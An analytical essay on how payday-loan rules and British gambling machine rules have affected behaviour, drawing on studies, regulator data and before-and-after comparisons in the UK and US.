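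To find out whether borrowers wanted to change, the researchers offered some of them $100 if they took no payday loan in the next eight weeks. Before learning whether they would get this offer, participants chose between it and various sums of guaranteed cash, which showed how much they valued it. They expected the offer to cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent.

For someone content with their own borrowing, the offer should be worth about $40. A 50 per cent chance of staying debt-free gives an expected payment of $50, but 20 percentage points of that chance come from giving up loans the person would otherwise have taken. Those loans would be worth anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $100 to the borrower. If they average $50, giving them up costs 20 per cent of $50, or $10, which leaves $40.

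Borrowers valued the offer at $52. The extra $12 suggests that they saw the pressure to stop as a benefit in itself. That figure probably understates how much they wanted the pressure, because they disliked risk and should have valued an uncertain reward at less than its average payout. The same people valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42. When asked directly, 54 per cent said they would very much like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 per cent said they wanted none.

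The offer reduced borrowing by about 4 percentage points, far less than the 20 borrowers had expected. Some people may have forgotten the offer, since recipients claimed only 44 per cent of the $100 gift cards. This does not undermine the $12 estimate, which depends on what borrowers expected when they chose. But it shows that people who accurately predict their usual behaviour can still be badly wrong about what will change it.

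### The estimated effect of bans and rollover limits

Allcott and colleagues then built a model in which a person multiplies all future costs and benefits by an extra factor, β, when weighing them against the present. A β of 1 means no special preference for the present. With a β of 0.74, a $100 cost next payday weighs about as much as $74 today, so renewing the loan looks better than repaying it. The researchers estimated that borrowers' β was between 0.74 and 0.83. Borrowers' beliefs about their future β were only slightly too high, between 0.76 and 0.87, so they were aware of most of their bias toward the present.

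The researchers used the model to simulate how much borrowers gain from payday loans, judged by their long-run preferences. With loans capped at $500, borrowers with the estimated self-control problem (β) got 89 to 96 per cent of the benefit that someone without one would get. A ban made them worse off, whether it ended all such borrowing or pushed them to loans with a 25 per cent fee instead of 15 per cent. A lower cap on loan size also hurt them. A rollover limit that required repayment by the third payday helped slightly in the main simulations, because it brought repayment closer to what borrowers wanted in the long run. It did harm in other simulations, where the hardship of repaying varied sharply from one payday to the next, because some people had to repay when it was hardest.

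The study by Allcott and colleagues undermines the common argument that a ban protects borrowers who don't realize they will borrow again. Marginal Revolution's *Banning Payday Loans Harms Borrowers* (2021) overstates the research by presenting it as finding that most common regulations make borrowers worse off. That result comes from a simulation, which takes people's initial need for cash as given and assumes that their only biases are a preference for the present and mistaken predictions. Allcott and colleagues advise against relying on the exact numbers. They also point out that Indiana already caps fees and loan sizes, so their results do not support deregulation.

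### Two kinds of vulnerability

A new borrower who wrongly expects to repay next month lacks information, and telling people what usually happens can help. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-time borrowers borrowed less after learning about the fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing. Slot players misled by losses disguised as wins have a similar problem, and a clearer display is a sensible remedy.

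An experienced borrower who expects to borrow again, but wishes they wouldn't, would learn nothing from such a warning. They need a measure that still holds when they are tempted, such as a binding limit, a compulsory break between loans or self-exclusion. The same would apply to a chatbot user who knows they will spend longer chatting than they want to but cannot stop. Allowing more time may not be enough, as another study cited by Allcott and colleagues found that payday borrowers given longer to repay did not repay more.

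Binding limits have drawbacks, and many borrowers who wanted more motivation to avoid debt still thought that restrictions on repeat borrowing would be bad for them. Someone whose car breaks down the day after repaying a loan may need to borrow again, and may be neither deceived nor weak-willed. The useful remedy for that person is cheaper credit or more savings.

### Profiting from vulnerable customers and targeting them

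*Payday Lending Regs on the Way After CFPB Issues Critical Report* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2014) quotes the CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, as saying one could conclude that the industry's business model "depends on people becoming stuck in these loans for the long term". The loan records support this as a claim about revenue, but they do not show that lenders seek out people who will get stuck. A lender that offers everyone the same loan at the same fee will still earn most of its revenue from repeat borrowers. It also does not necessarily make unusual profits from them. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that lenders' pre-tax profit was below 9 per cent of fees.

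Evidence of targeting could include bonus offers triggered by a run of heavy losses, or staff instructions to press struggling borrowers to renew their loans. The Gambling Commission wants operators to use spending data to find and help customers in financial difficulty, but a betting firm could use the same data to decide who gets a free bet.

A ban on targeting would therefore do little to restrain a lender that treats every customer alike and depends on renewals for its income. A limit on the number of renewals would restrain that lender without requiring the regulator to prove intent.

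## Before-and-after studies of gambling machine rules

Like a limit on loan renewals, a limit on stakes or speed of play applies to every customer, whatever the firm intended. Britain has introduced several such limits since 2019. Researchers can judge them by comparing gambling before and after each one took effect. Unlike laboratory work, these studies observe real gamblers risking their own money. But other things can change at the same time, such as a pandemic closing betting shops or operators counting sessions differently. The comparison is more convincing when researchers can also track a similar product that the rule didn't cover.

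### The £2 limit in betting shops

Fixed-odds betting terminals are touch-screen machines in British betting shops, best known for roulette. In April 2019 the government cut their maximum stake from £100 to £2. Before the cut, a player who made one maximum bet a minute on roulette staked £6,000 an hour. On average, the house keeps one thirty-seventh of the stakes on a single-zero wheel, so the player's expected loss was about £162 an hour. With £2 bets, it is about £3.24. The cut did not change the expected loss for someone who was already betting £1 a spin.

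The cut's effect on actual gambling is hard to isolate. Bookmakers briefly offered lookalike games that the limit did not apply to, and within a year the pandemic had closed the shops. The Gambling Commission's current series of operator data starts only in March 2020, so it does not cover the period before the cut.

Some of the money may have moved to other venues. *Proposed changes to Gambling Commission fees*, a government document, reports that between 2022/23 and 2024/25 high-street arcades had their highest revenue since the Gambling Act 2005 came into force, and attributes this to growth in one category of slot machine. Former betting-shop customers could have contributed to that growth. But it came at least three years after the stake cut, while the industry was recovering from the pandemic, so the timing is poor evidence that the money moved.

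The legal maximum stake is also a poor guide to what people spend. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) reports that from January to March 2026, the average session cost the player £12.48 on a betting-shop machine and £3.82 on online slots. Dividing revenue by spins gives a loss of about 9p a spin in the shops and 3p online, even though the maximum stake is £2 in the shops and £5 online. Average spending depends mostly on who plays, what they choose to stake and how much the game keeps.

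### Speed, autoplay and celebrated losses

The Gambling Commission (2021) announced design rules for online slots in February 2021 and gave operators until 31 October to comply. The rules prohibit autoplay, spins shorter than 2.5 seconds, and features that speed up play or give an illusion of control. They also prohibit sounds or images that celebrate "losses disguised as wins", in which a spin returns no more than the stake. Operators must show players their net winnings or losses and the time they have spent playing. The Commission also stopped all online gambling operators from offering "reverse withdrawals", which let customers cancel a withdrawal and gamble the money instead.

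The Commission based its assessment on research about the features because it had no results from the rules themselves. It said that some players using autoplay lost track of their play, and that the other features were associated with more intense play, loss of control or binges. An association is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people already losing control may prefer autoplay. Laboratory studies provide better evidence on disguised losses.

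A rough comparison suggests slots players now spend less. The Commission put average spending at £67 a month per slots player in its 2021 announcement. Dividing slots revenue by monthly active accounts gives about £54 for early 2026, a fifth less before adjusting for inflation. But the earlier figure comes from the pandemic, and the Commission may have calculated it differently. An influx of casual players would also lower the average without anyone cutting back. Even if the fall is real, the Commission had banned gambling on credit cards and tightened the rules on "VIP" customers at around the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the design rules alone.

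The speed limit is particularly hard to assess from averages. In early 2026 the average online session had 124 spins in 15 minutes, or about one every seven seconds. That figure includes pauses, but it suggests that most players don't stay close to the limit of one spin every 2.5 seconds for long. Any benefit would therefore go to the fastest players, and a researcher would have to look at their accounts separately.

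A before-and-after study also depends on operators obeying the rule. In October 2025, four years after the deadline, the Commission fined the company behind Betfred's website because some of its slots celebrated losses as wins and some failed to display the player's net position (*£240,000 fine for Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited*, 2025). The firm removed the games promptly. It had already paid £2.87 million in 2022 for failures in social responsibility and money-laundering controls. The 2025 case suggests that the rule is enforceable, but one case can't establish how common celebrated losses still are.

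### The online stake limits

Britain limited stakes on online slots to £5 a spin on 9 April 2025, and to £2 for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. These limits, together with the minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin, limit how much a player can lose in an hour. A player can make at most 1,440 spins an hour, which at £5 a spin is £7,200 in stakes. If the game keeps 5 per cent of stakes, the expected loss at that rate is £360 an hour, or £144 for a player under 25.

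The Commission has published four quarters of data since then. The table gives each quarter's figures for online slots and the change from a year earlier. The first row comes from SBC News (2025), a gambling trade publication, and the next two come from the Gambling Commission's November 2025 and February 2026 releases of *Market impact data on gambling behaviour*. The last row comes from the *Market overview*. Revenue is gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings), which is roughly what customers lost.

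| Quarter | Slots revenue | Spins | Sessions over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | £745m (+14%) | 24.4bn (+8%) | 8.8m (−9%) |
| July to September 2025 | £747m (+9%) | 24.4bn (+4%) | 8.6m (−15%) |
| October to December 2025 | £788m (+10%) | 25.7bn (+7%) | 8.9m (−16%) |
| January to March 2026 | £773m (+12%) | 25.1bn (+7%) | 8.9m (−12%) |

Over the full year, slots revenue rose by about 11 per cent. In the last quarter it rose by 12 per cent, according to the monthly tables in the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026). Active accounts rose by 5.9 per cent that quarter, and the average loss per spin rose by 4.7 per cent, from 2.94p to 3.08p. Spins per account rose by only 1.2 per cent, so the tables don't support the explanation that players made up for smaller bets by spinning more. The higher loss per spin is odd under a new stake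 limit. Players betting below the limit may have raised their stakes, or the games may have kept a larger share of the money bet, but the tables don't show which.

Revenue could still be lower than it would have been without the limits, but its growth did not slow after they took effect. Online casino revenue, which includes slots, had grown from £3.2 billion in 2019/20 to £5 billion in 2024/25, or about 9 per cent a year. It then grew by 14.8 per cent in 2025/26, to £5.7 billion, according to Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*.

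Other online casino games provide a better comparison because the slots limit does not cover them. Their revenue rose by 11.3 per cent in early 2026, compared with 12.2 per cent for slots. The comparison is imperfect because a slots player who wants to bet £20 can switch to roulette. But switching would raise revenue from the other games and reduce it for slots, and slots still grew slightly faster. The comparison shows no sign that the limits reduced total slots revenue.

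That conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the limit could have spared a small group heavy losses without visibly changing total revenue. If games keep 5 per cent of stakes, a loss of 3p a spin implies an average stake of about 60p, far below £5. If bets above £5 used to supply 5 per cent of revenue, and the limit halved the losses of the gamblers who placed them, total revenue would fall by 2.5 per cent, which 11 per cent growth elsewhere would easily hide. The published figures also don't separate players by age, so they provide no evidence about the £2 limit for young adults.

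### Why fewer long sessions may mean little

In early 2026, 4.4 per cent of online slots sessions lasted more than an hour, down from 5.9 per cent a year earlier, and the average session fell from 17 minutes to 15. However, the Commission warns that during the year some operators changed how they measure sessions.

A change in how operators treat breaks could produce the whole pattern. Suppose someone plays for 50 minutes, stops for 15 minutes to eat, and plays for another 40. An operator that ignores the break records one session of 105 minutes. One that ends the session at the break records two, both under an hour. For the same play, the second method gives more sessions, a shorter average and fewer long sessions. In the actual figures, the number of sessions rose by 18 per cent while the number of long sessions fell by 12 per cent.

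Measures that do not depend on how operators divide play into sessions are less encouraging. Total spins rose by 7 per cent. Multiplying the number of sessions by their average length suggests that total playing time rose by about 4 per cent, but the Commission rounds the average to whole minutes, so the true change could be slightly negative. It is also unclear why a stake limit would shorten sessions, since a gambler with £50 to lose can make it last longer with smaller bets.

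Some players may really have cut their sessions short. Operators could check by applying the same counting method, old or new, to both sets of data.

### The official evaluation

The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), a British research institute, is evaluating the online stake limits and other recent changes, including checks on financially vulnerable customers and new rules on direct marketing. In *Evaluation update* (2026), Sutcliffe, who manages policy evaluation at the Commission, says the report is due by the end of 2026. NatCen is using surveys of gamblers and operators, interviews, focus groups, diaries kept by young gamblers, and data from several operators.

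NatCen could use the operator data to answer the question that the quarterly totals can't resolve. It could identify accounts that often bet more than £5 before April 2025 and check whether their total losses fell by more than those of accounts that bet just under £5. Heavy gamblers often cut back after an unusually bad spell anyway, so NatCen would have to allow for this to avoid overstating the limit's effect.

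The lower limit for young adults offers a better test. A 24-year-old may stake up to £2 and a 25-year-old up to £5, but they are otherwise much alike. If losses fell among 24-year-olds but not 25-year-olds, the £2 limit would be the most likely reason. Records from a few operators would still miss customers who moved to another site, so the surveys matter too.

### Voluntary and binding limits

A stake limit restricts the size of each bet but not the number of bets. Limits on total losses, deposits or time restrict how much a player spends or plays overall, but most operators leave it to customers to set them. Judging by Nower's figures for young bettors in New Jersey, few do.

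Besides having low uptake, limit-setting tools are hard to evaluate because the people who use them often want to cut down already and might have spent less anyway. A randomised trial avoids this problem by prompting half the customers to set a limit and comparing everyone in that half, including those who ignored the prompt, with everyone in the other half. The trial should measure how much customers lose, preferably across all the firms they use, because a prompt could double the number of people with limits without reducing losses if they set the limits too high to matter or carry on gambling at another site.

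Small differences in definition also affect how well a limit works. Since 30 September 2026, the Gambling Commission has required online operators to offer customers the option of a "gross" deposit limit, which counts all the money they pay in. Only gross limits may be called "deposit limits". Suppose a player with a limit of £100 a week deposits £100 and later withdraws £80. Under a gross limit, the player cannot deposit again that week. A net limit subtracts withdrawals, so the player could put the £80 back. A gross limit therefore better protects money that the player has decided to take out.

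The Commission has written similar tools into its rules for physical machines. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that new machines in the category covering most casino, arcade and betting-shop slots will need time and loss limits and an on-screen display of the player's net position. The same rules ban "turbo" play, which speeds up the game, and "slam-stop" buttons. The provision on limits takes effect on 30 June 2027, and from 3 October 2028 staff must also act on alerts that the limits trigger (Gambling Commission, *Upcoming changes*, 2026). Those staff work for a business that earns money when the customer keeps playing.

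Existing machines are exempt from the new limits, so a player who dislikes the limits may be able to move to an older machine a few feet away, which would weaken the rule for years. The exemption also lets researchers compare old and new machines in the same venue. They would need to follow players as well as machines, because a fall in losses on the new machines could just mean that the heaviest gamblers had moved to the old ones.

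Norway has gone much further towards binding limits. In 2006 it stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, and in 2007 it withdrew the machines. The state gambling company later installed replacements that require a personal card and have compulsory loss limits. Because one company runs these machines and the card identifies the player, someone who reaches the limit cannot continue on another machine, whereas a British gambler who reaches a limit with one online firm can open an account with another.

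The Norwegian reforms are more useful as an example of how to build a binding limit than as evidence of what the limit achieved on its own. The changes came close together, so a later fall in gambling or in helpline calls could be due to the end of banknote payments, the removal of the old machines or the limits on the new ones. To isolate the effect of the limits, researchers would need to compare the new machines with similar ones that had no limits, but Norway had withdrawn those.

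GamStop, Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling, is voluntary, but anyone who joins is barred from every licensed gambling site for a set period and cannot simply cancel. This suits people who know they will be tempted, like the experienced payday borrowers who wanted help to stop. It also solves the problem of multiple accounts, at least among licensed firms. Comparing members with other gamblers would be a poor test of how well it works, since people often sign up at their worst moment and some would have improved anyway.

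### Displacement to illegal sites

GamStop self-exclusion covers only licensed operators, and unlicensed sites can profit from that gap. A consumer study by the Gambling Commission and Yonder Consulting identified four groups who use illegal sites: self-excluders, people with some skill who sought the sites out, people who arrived through friends, and people who ended up there by accident. In October 2026 the Commission published further research, which found that searches for sites "not on GamStop" and wariness of data checks were both important in pushing people towards illegal sites, according to *Gambling Commission: Access Friction Pushes Players To Illegal Sites* (2026).

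Stake limits may also contribute to the use of illegal sites. In earlier Commission research, covered by SBC News in November 2025, users of these sites said they were attracted by the absence of stake limits, along with better odds, games unavailable elsewhere, payment in cryptocurrency and weak identity checks. This doesn't show that the limits introduced in April 2025 increased illegal gambling, because people who like betting without a limit may have used illegal sites long before then.

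Bank records are a better guide to behaviour. In October 2026 the Commission published a study of people who had agreed to share their transactions, which found 3,426 payments to illegal operators (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). Among people who repeatedly paid illegal operators, 91 per cent also used licensed ones, and 45 per cent scored at least 8, the usual threshold for problem gambling, on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (*UKGC Study*, 2026).

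The 91 per cent figure counts against the idea that restrictions drive people out of the licensed market altogether. Most of these gamblers used both markets, so rules for licensed sites still governed part of their play. Displacement could still be harmful, because a person who loses £500 at a licensed site and then another £500 at an illegal one also counts as a user of both. The high rate of problem gambling suggests that people on illegal sites are often those who most need the rules' protection. The volunteers may also differ from other gamblers, and their bank records can miss bets paid for in cryptocurrency.

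To connect this with the stake limits, researchers would need to know whether payments to illegal sites rose after April 2025, especially among people who used to bet more than £5 a spin. Web traffic data cannot show this. SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026) reports that the Commission found no clear pattern in visits to illegal sites, but a huge rise in the use of VPNs, which disguise a visitor's location, to reach them. That rise followed the Online Safety Act's new requirements in July 2025, three months after the £5 limit. It cannot be attributed to the stake limit, because the Act led many people to use VPNs for reasons unrelated to gambling.

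A limit can reduce total losses even if it drives some gamblers to illegal sites. For example, ten heavy gamblers might each lose £1,000 a month before a new limit. Afterwards, eight might stay with licensed sites and lose £600 each, while two move to illegal sites and lose £1,500 each. The group's total losses would fall from £10,000 to £7,800, although two people would be much worse off. With these figures, the limit would fail to reduce total losses only if at least five of the ten moved. A regulator therefore needs to know how many people switch and how much more they lose, and the British studies have not yet measured either for the stake limits.

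## Before-and-after studies of payday loan rules

Displacement is easier to measure in lending than in gambling, because surveys and credit records can show what people borrow when a rule takes away their usual loan. The rules also vary more. Some governments require only warnings, others cap the price of payday loans or limit renewals, and several US states have effectively banned them. Researchers have used comparison groups to study warnings and bans. There are detailed official statistics on Britain's price cap, but the regulator did not try to separate the cap's effect from those of other new rules.

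### Warnings about cost

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested three messages with a large American lender in 2008. Staff at 77 stores in 11 states handed customers their cash in either the company's ordinary envelope or one that carried one of the messages. A random schedule determined which envelope each store used each day.

One message compared annual interest rates: 443 per cent for a typical payday loan, 18 per cent for a car loan, 16 per cent for a credit card and 10 per cent for a subprime mortgage. Another showed that borrowing $300 from a payday lender costs $45 for two weeks and $270 for three months, compared with $2.50 and $15 on a credit card. The third showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it.

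Customers who got the ordinary envelope borrowed in 54 per cent of the pay periods that followed. The dollar message cut that share by 5.9 percentage points, or 11 per cent, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to 10. The other messages appeared to cut it by 3.5 and 3.7 points, but in the main analysis chance could explain those effects. Chance could also explain the differences between the messages. A savings planner included in some envelopes made no difference.

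Only about a fifth of customers agreed to take part, and the records covered one lender for less than four months. Customers who resented the message could have gone to a competitor. Bertrand and Morse looked separately at stores with two or fewer competitors nearby and found that the dollar message had as large an effect there, but that check involved only a few hundred people.

The customers had taken out an average of nine loans in the previous year, and Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that such experienced borrowers know they will borrow again. A phone survey of 185 participants points to a possible reason a message could still influence them. About 40 per cent said they did not know what it costs to borrow $300 for three months, and most of those who gave a figure named the fee for a single pay period. A borrower can correctly expect to renew a loan five times without ever multiplying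 the fee by six. Experienced borrowers may therefore learn more from a warning that states the total cost than their accurate predictions suggest.

The timing may also have mattered. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) points out that people who walk into a payday store have already decided to borrow, so a warning at the counter comes too late. Borrowers took the envelope home, and it also showed the due date, which gave them a reason to keep it.

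From January 2012, Texas law required lenders to give customers a sheet combining the experiment's three messages before every loan. *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas* (Wang and Burke, 2021) compared lenders' records from Texas with those from states that had not changed their laws. Loan volume in Texas fell by 13 per cent over the first six months and showed no sign of recovering. Lenders did not raise their prices to compensate. However, the average loan shrank only slightly, and customers who did borrow renewed about as often as before, so the sheet seems to have worked mainly by discouraging some people from starting to borrow.

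### Britain's price cap

On 2 January 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer credit in Britain, capped the price of payday loans. Daily interest and fees may not exceed 0.8 per cent of the sum borrowed, default fees may not exceed £15, and total charges may not exceed the sum borrowed.

Someone who borrows £100 for 30 days can therefore owe at most £24 in charges. Before the cap, rates reached 4 per cent a day, according to the FCA's *High-cost short-term credit*, so the same loan could have cost £120. If the borrower doesn't repay, the lender can add the £15 fee and continue to charge 80p a day. The charges reach £100 on the 107th day and stop there, so the borrower never has to repay more than £200 in total, and the lender earns nothing more by leaving the debt unpaid.

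The FCA published its review, *High-cost credit* (2017), two years later. The first three rows of the table compare 2013 with 2016, and the last two compare the market before and after the cap.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the year | 1.7 million | 760,000 |
| Loans in the year | 10.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Total lent in the year | £2.5bn | Just over £1bn |
| Typical cost of a loan | Over £100 | About £60 |
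| Share of lenders' revenue from late payment and default | About half | 20–25% |

Default rates in 2016 were about a third of their 2014 level. The FCA estimated that borrowers saved £150 million a year, which is roughly £40 a loan for 760,000 people taking out five loans each.

The cap probably caused most of the fall in prices, but a smaller share of the fall in lending. In the first half of 2015 lenders made 54 per cent fewer loans than a year earlier, but only 28 per cent fewer than in the second half of 2014, so lending had already fallen by about 36 per cent between the two halves of 2014, before the cap took effect. The FCA had taken over regulation that year and introduced other restrictions. Lenders had also known since December 2013 that a cap was coming, and may have cut some of their lending to prepare for it.

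Borrowing remained risky after the cap lowered prices. First-time borrowers were more likely to have trouble with their other debts than their credit histories would predict, and this extra risk was the same just before and just after the cap. Repeat borrowing also continued, because lenders can charge up to the cap again on each new loan. In 2016 a tenth of borrowers took out 12 or more loans. If that tenth was 76,000 people, they took out at least a quarter of all loans.

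Critics of the cap had expected lenders to turn away their riskiest customers, who would then go to loan sharks. The FCA surveyed 1,800 people, including recent applicants whom lenders had refused. Of the refused applicants, 60 per cent did not borrow elsewhere, about 25 per cent borrowed from informal sources such as friends or family, and 15 per cent used another formal credit product. Only 1 per cent said they had missed a bill because they didn't get the loan.

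In the same survey, 63 per cent of refused applicants thought the refusal was for the best, while 61 per cent of successful applicants were happy that they had taken the loan. Both groups may be right, if lenders refused the right people. But people also tend to accept whatever happened to them, so these opinions are weak evidence that refusals under the cap helped.

Among refused applicants who had borrowed informally, 3 per cent said the person they approached lends for a living. The FCA saw no clear sign that illegal lending had increased. This finding is also tentative because, as the FCA acknowledged, people who use illegal lenders are hard to reach and reluctant to talk, so a survey could miss the people critics worried about.

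### Compensation and the fall of Wonga

The cap applied to new loans, but customers could also complain about old ones to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms, if the lender had never properly checked whether they could afford to repay. Complaints about payday loans rose by 227 per cent in 2016. The ombudsman upheld 59 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent of complaints about all financial products, and said that most were about loans taken out some time ago.

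Wonga, Britain's best-known payday lender, went into administration in August 2018 after a surge in compensation claims over its treatment of past customers. The price cap had also reduced what it could earn from new customers, but Wonga might have survived either problem alone, so its collapse is poor evidence that a cap drives lenders out of business. About 30 other firms were still making payday loans at the end of 2016, far more than the FCA had expected.

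Compensation lets a regulator remove the profit from loans that a firm should never have made, even if no rule prohibited their design. But a borrower may wait years for a refund, and customers of an insolvent lender usually recover only part of what it owes them.

### Limits on rollovers and withdrawals

Limiting rollovers restores some friction, because the borrower eventually has to find the money to repay. Many US states have banned rollovers, but Wang and Burke say that these bans have had little effect because lenders write a new loan instead of extending the old one.

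Austin and Dallas wrote their rules to cover new loans as well. Under city ordinances that took effect in January 2012, a borrower must repay a quarter of the original loan at each renewal, and a new loan within seven days of the last one counts as a renewal. Someone who borrows $400 at the usual Texas price of $20 per $100 pays fees of $80, $60, $40 and $20 as the debt shrinks, and has repaid the loan after four pay periods and $200 in fees. Without the rule, the same borrower could pay $320 in fees over those four periods and still owe $400.

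The ordinances also limited each loan to 20 per cent of the borrower's gross monthly income. The average Texas borrower earned $2,459 a month and so could borrow up to $492, slightly more than the average loan of $472. The repayment schedule probably restricted more people than the size limit did.

Wang and Burke found no effect in either city until enforcement began, in May 2012 in Austin and mid-June in Dallas. Loan volume then fell by 61 per cent in Austin and 44 per cent in Dallas. The records end in June, so the Austin estimate rests on two months of enforcement and the Dallas estimate on about two weeks. Lending did not increase at stores just outside the city limits. The delay before enforcement can mislead a before-and-after study, because a researcher who dated the rules from January would have concluded that they did very little.

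In 2014, Britain also limited rollovers and the number of times a lender may try to take a payment from a borrower's bank account. Payday lenders usually get permission to collect the debt directly on payday. If the account is empty, they can try again, and the bank may charge the customer for each failed attempt. Under the US federal rule, lenders must stop after two failed attempts in a row unless the borrower gives new permission. This gives the borrower a chance to pay rent first or negotiate.

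There is little separate evidence on how well the withdrawal limits work. The FCA introduced its limits shortly before the price cap, so the fall in defaults it reports reflects all of these measures together. The FCA identifies the rollover limit and the cap as the main reasons lenders moved towards longer loans with several repayments. More borrowers then missed a single payment, as expected with more payments due, but fewer defaulted.

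### Bans and what people borrow instead

Some US states have banned payday loans outright, while others have capped interest so low that lenders leave. *Consumer Borrowing After Payday Loan Bans* (Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff, 2016) uses national surveys from 2009 and 2011, each covering more than 45,000 households, to study how these laws affected borrowing. Arizona, Montana and New Hampshire had introduced bans early enough for the 2011 survey to show their effects. The paper compares the change in borrowing in those three states with the change in states that did not change their laws.

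Far fewer people took payday loans after the bans, but more borrowed from pawnshops. The total number using high-cost credit did not fall, except among people with the lowest incomes, who were less likely to switch. Credit records, which also covered a ban in Washington, D.C., showed no increase in the use of credit cards or other mainstream loans. This is somewhat surprising, because only 16 per cent of payday borrowers in the survey said they chose one because they didn't qualify for a bank loan. Many more mentioned speed or convenience.

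Even if the number of borrowers stays the same, those who switch from payday loans to pawn loans may borrow less and pay less. A typical payday loan is $375 and costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or about $112 in total if the borrower renews it once. The average pawn loan is $100 and costs $20 for a month. However, pawnbrokers lend only 25 to 65 per cent of what an item would sell for, so a customer who can't repay $100 may lose something worth between $154 and $400.

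Researchers disagree about whether bans lead to trouble with bank accounts. Bhutta and colleagues found that banks closed more accounts against customers' wishes after the bans, but they cite a study of Georgia's ban that found fewer such closures. Morgan, Strain and Seblani found that bounced cheques and banks' overdraft income increased after bans. But *Payday borrowing and household outcomes* reports that households in states with bans bounced 17 per cent fewer cheques and consumed 3 per cent more after they lost access to payday loans. The switch to pawnshops suggests that bans shift some borrowing elsewhere, but these results do not show whether people end up better or worse off.

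Whether payday loans help borrowers may depend on why they need the money. In *For Better and for Worse*, Dobridge (2016) found that access to payday loans helped households keep up their spending after hurricanes and blizzards. A ban takes loans away from families with storm damage as well as from people who repeatedly renew them.

British applicants seem to have switched to other borrowing much less than American ones, but the two findings cover different groups. The FCA surveyed people whom a lender had refused, while the American bans also affected customers whom lenders were willing to serve. Many of those customers had a regular income and could borrow elsewhere. A cap that leaves a legal market in place may therefore cause less displacement than a ban, even if both reduce payday lending by a similar amount.

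Colorado tried something between the two in 2010, when it gave borrowers at least six months to repay, turning the usual two-week loan into an instalment loan. Lenders kept operating and charging relatively high rates, so Bhutta and colleagues did not count the change as a ban. A borrower with a $300 debt can repay $50 a month, plus charges, instead of the whole sum on one payday. This addresses the main reason for rollovers while keeping the loan available. Britain's fall in defaults fits that reasoning, although British lenders adopted instalments alongside several other changes.

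### The dispute over Illinois

In March 2021, Illinois capped the annual cost of consumer loans, including fees, at 36 per cent. Payday loans there had averaged 297 per cent, according to NPR Illinois (2024). A lender that could once have charged $45 on a two-week loan of $300 can now charge about $4. That would hardly cover the cost of the paperwork, so the cap in effect bans two-week loans.

The cap's supporters count this as success. The Woodstock Institute's *The PLPA Is Still Working; But the Predatory Lenders Strike Back!* (February 2026) says the number of licensed payday stores fell from 518 in 2011 to zero, while consumer lending as a whole remained "robust". But 2011 was ten years before the cap, so some stores may have closed for other reasons. *Nonprofit lauds impact of Illinois’ Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (Bessler, 2024) reported an earlier estimate by the institute that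 the law had saved consumers more than $600 million in interest and fees.

That estimate needs careful interpretation where people lost a loan instead of getting a cheaper one. A woman who would have paid $45 for a payday loan to avoid a $70 reconnection charge saves $45 in fees but ends up $25 worse off. If she would have renewed the loan five times, she saves $270 in fees and ends up $200 better off after paying the reconnection charge. The total saved in fees includes both kinds of cases and doesn't show how common each one is.

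The main study on the other side, by the economists Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller, compared unsecured instalment loans in Illinois and neighbouring Missouri before and after the cap. It found that the cap significantly reduced the supply of small loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Study of Illinois 36% interest rate cap finds reduced access to credit* (2023). Missouri is a reasonable comparison because it had no such cap and went through the same stage of the pandemic, but the data cover only about six months after the law.

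Some of the people who lost access clearly valued it. In an online survey of small-loan customers about nine months after the cap, nearly 80 per cent wanted the option of returning to their old lender, and more than 90 per cent said their previous loan had helped them at the time. Nearly 40 per cent said their finances had worsened, according to *Interest rate caps make loans less available to subprime borrowers*, an opinion piece in American Banker. We can't attribute the last figure to the cap without knowing how many similar people in Missouri would have said the same. The customers' wish to have the option back is harder to dismiss. It doesn't prove that the loans were good for them, but Allcott and colleagues found that even borrowers who want help to avoid debt often oppose restrictions.

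Woodstock's claim about consumer lending and the economists' claim about small loans could both be true. For example, lenders in a state might make 900 loans to people with good credit and 100 to people with poor credit. If the first number rose to 1,000 and the second fell to 20, the total number of loans would grow by 2 per cent, while the number made to people with poor credit would fall by four-fifths.

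The Federal Reserve Bank of New York later studied three states with 36 per cent caps, including Illinois. Independent Women's *Loan Rate Cap Leaves Vulnerable Illinois Residents With Few Options* (2026) uses the study to argue against the cap, because credit shrank and borrowers became no better at keeping up with their payments. Overall delinquency did not rise either, so the findings are evidence against both the claim that a cap will repair people's finances and the claim that it will ruin them. Some borrowers may have kept their high-cost loans through out-of-state lenders, which would make any effect of the cap look smaller.

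### Ability-to-repay tests

A price cap limits the cost of a loan for every borrower, while an ability-to-repay test requires the lender to check whether each borrower can afford it. In principle, the test allows a loan to a family with a temporary emergency but not to someone who would have to renew it repeatedly. Because lenders must turn away profitable business, the test depends heavily on supervision.

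In 2017 the CFPB adopted a federal test for payday loans, some loans secured on vehicles, and longer loans that end in one large payment. Under new leadership, it proposed dropping the test, saying this would give consumers more access to credit (*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Releases Notices of Proposed Rulemaking on Payday Lending*). It dropped the test in 2020, before lenders had to comply, so there is no before-and-after evidence on the test, and its repeal does not show that it failed.

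The CFPB kept the rule's limit on repeated withdrawals and its requirement to notify borrowers about payments. A court challenge then delayed these provisions until 30 March 2025, according to BankersOnline. On 28 March, the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcing them, as National Law Review's *CFPB Plans Limited Enforcement of Payday Lending Rule* (2025) reports.

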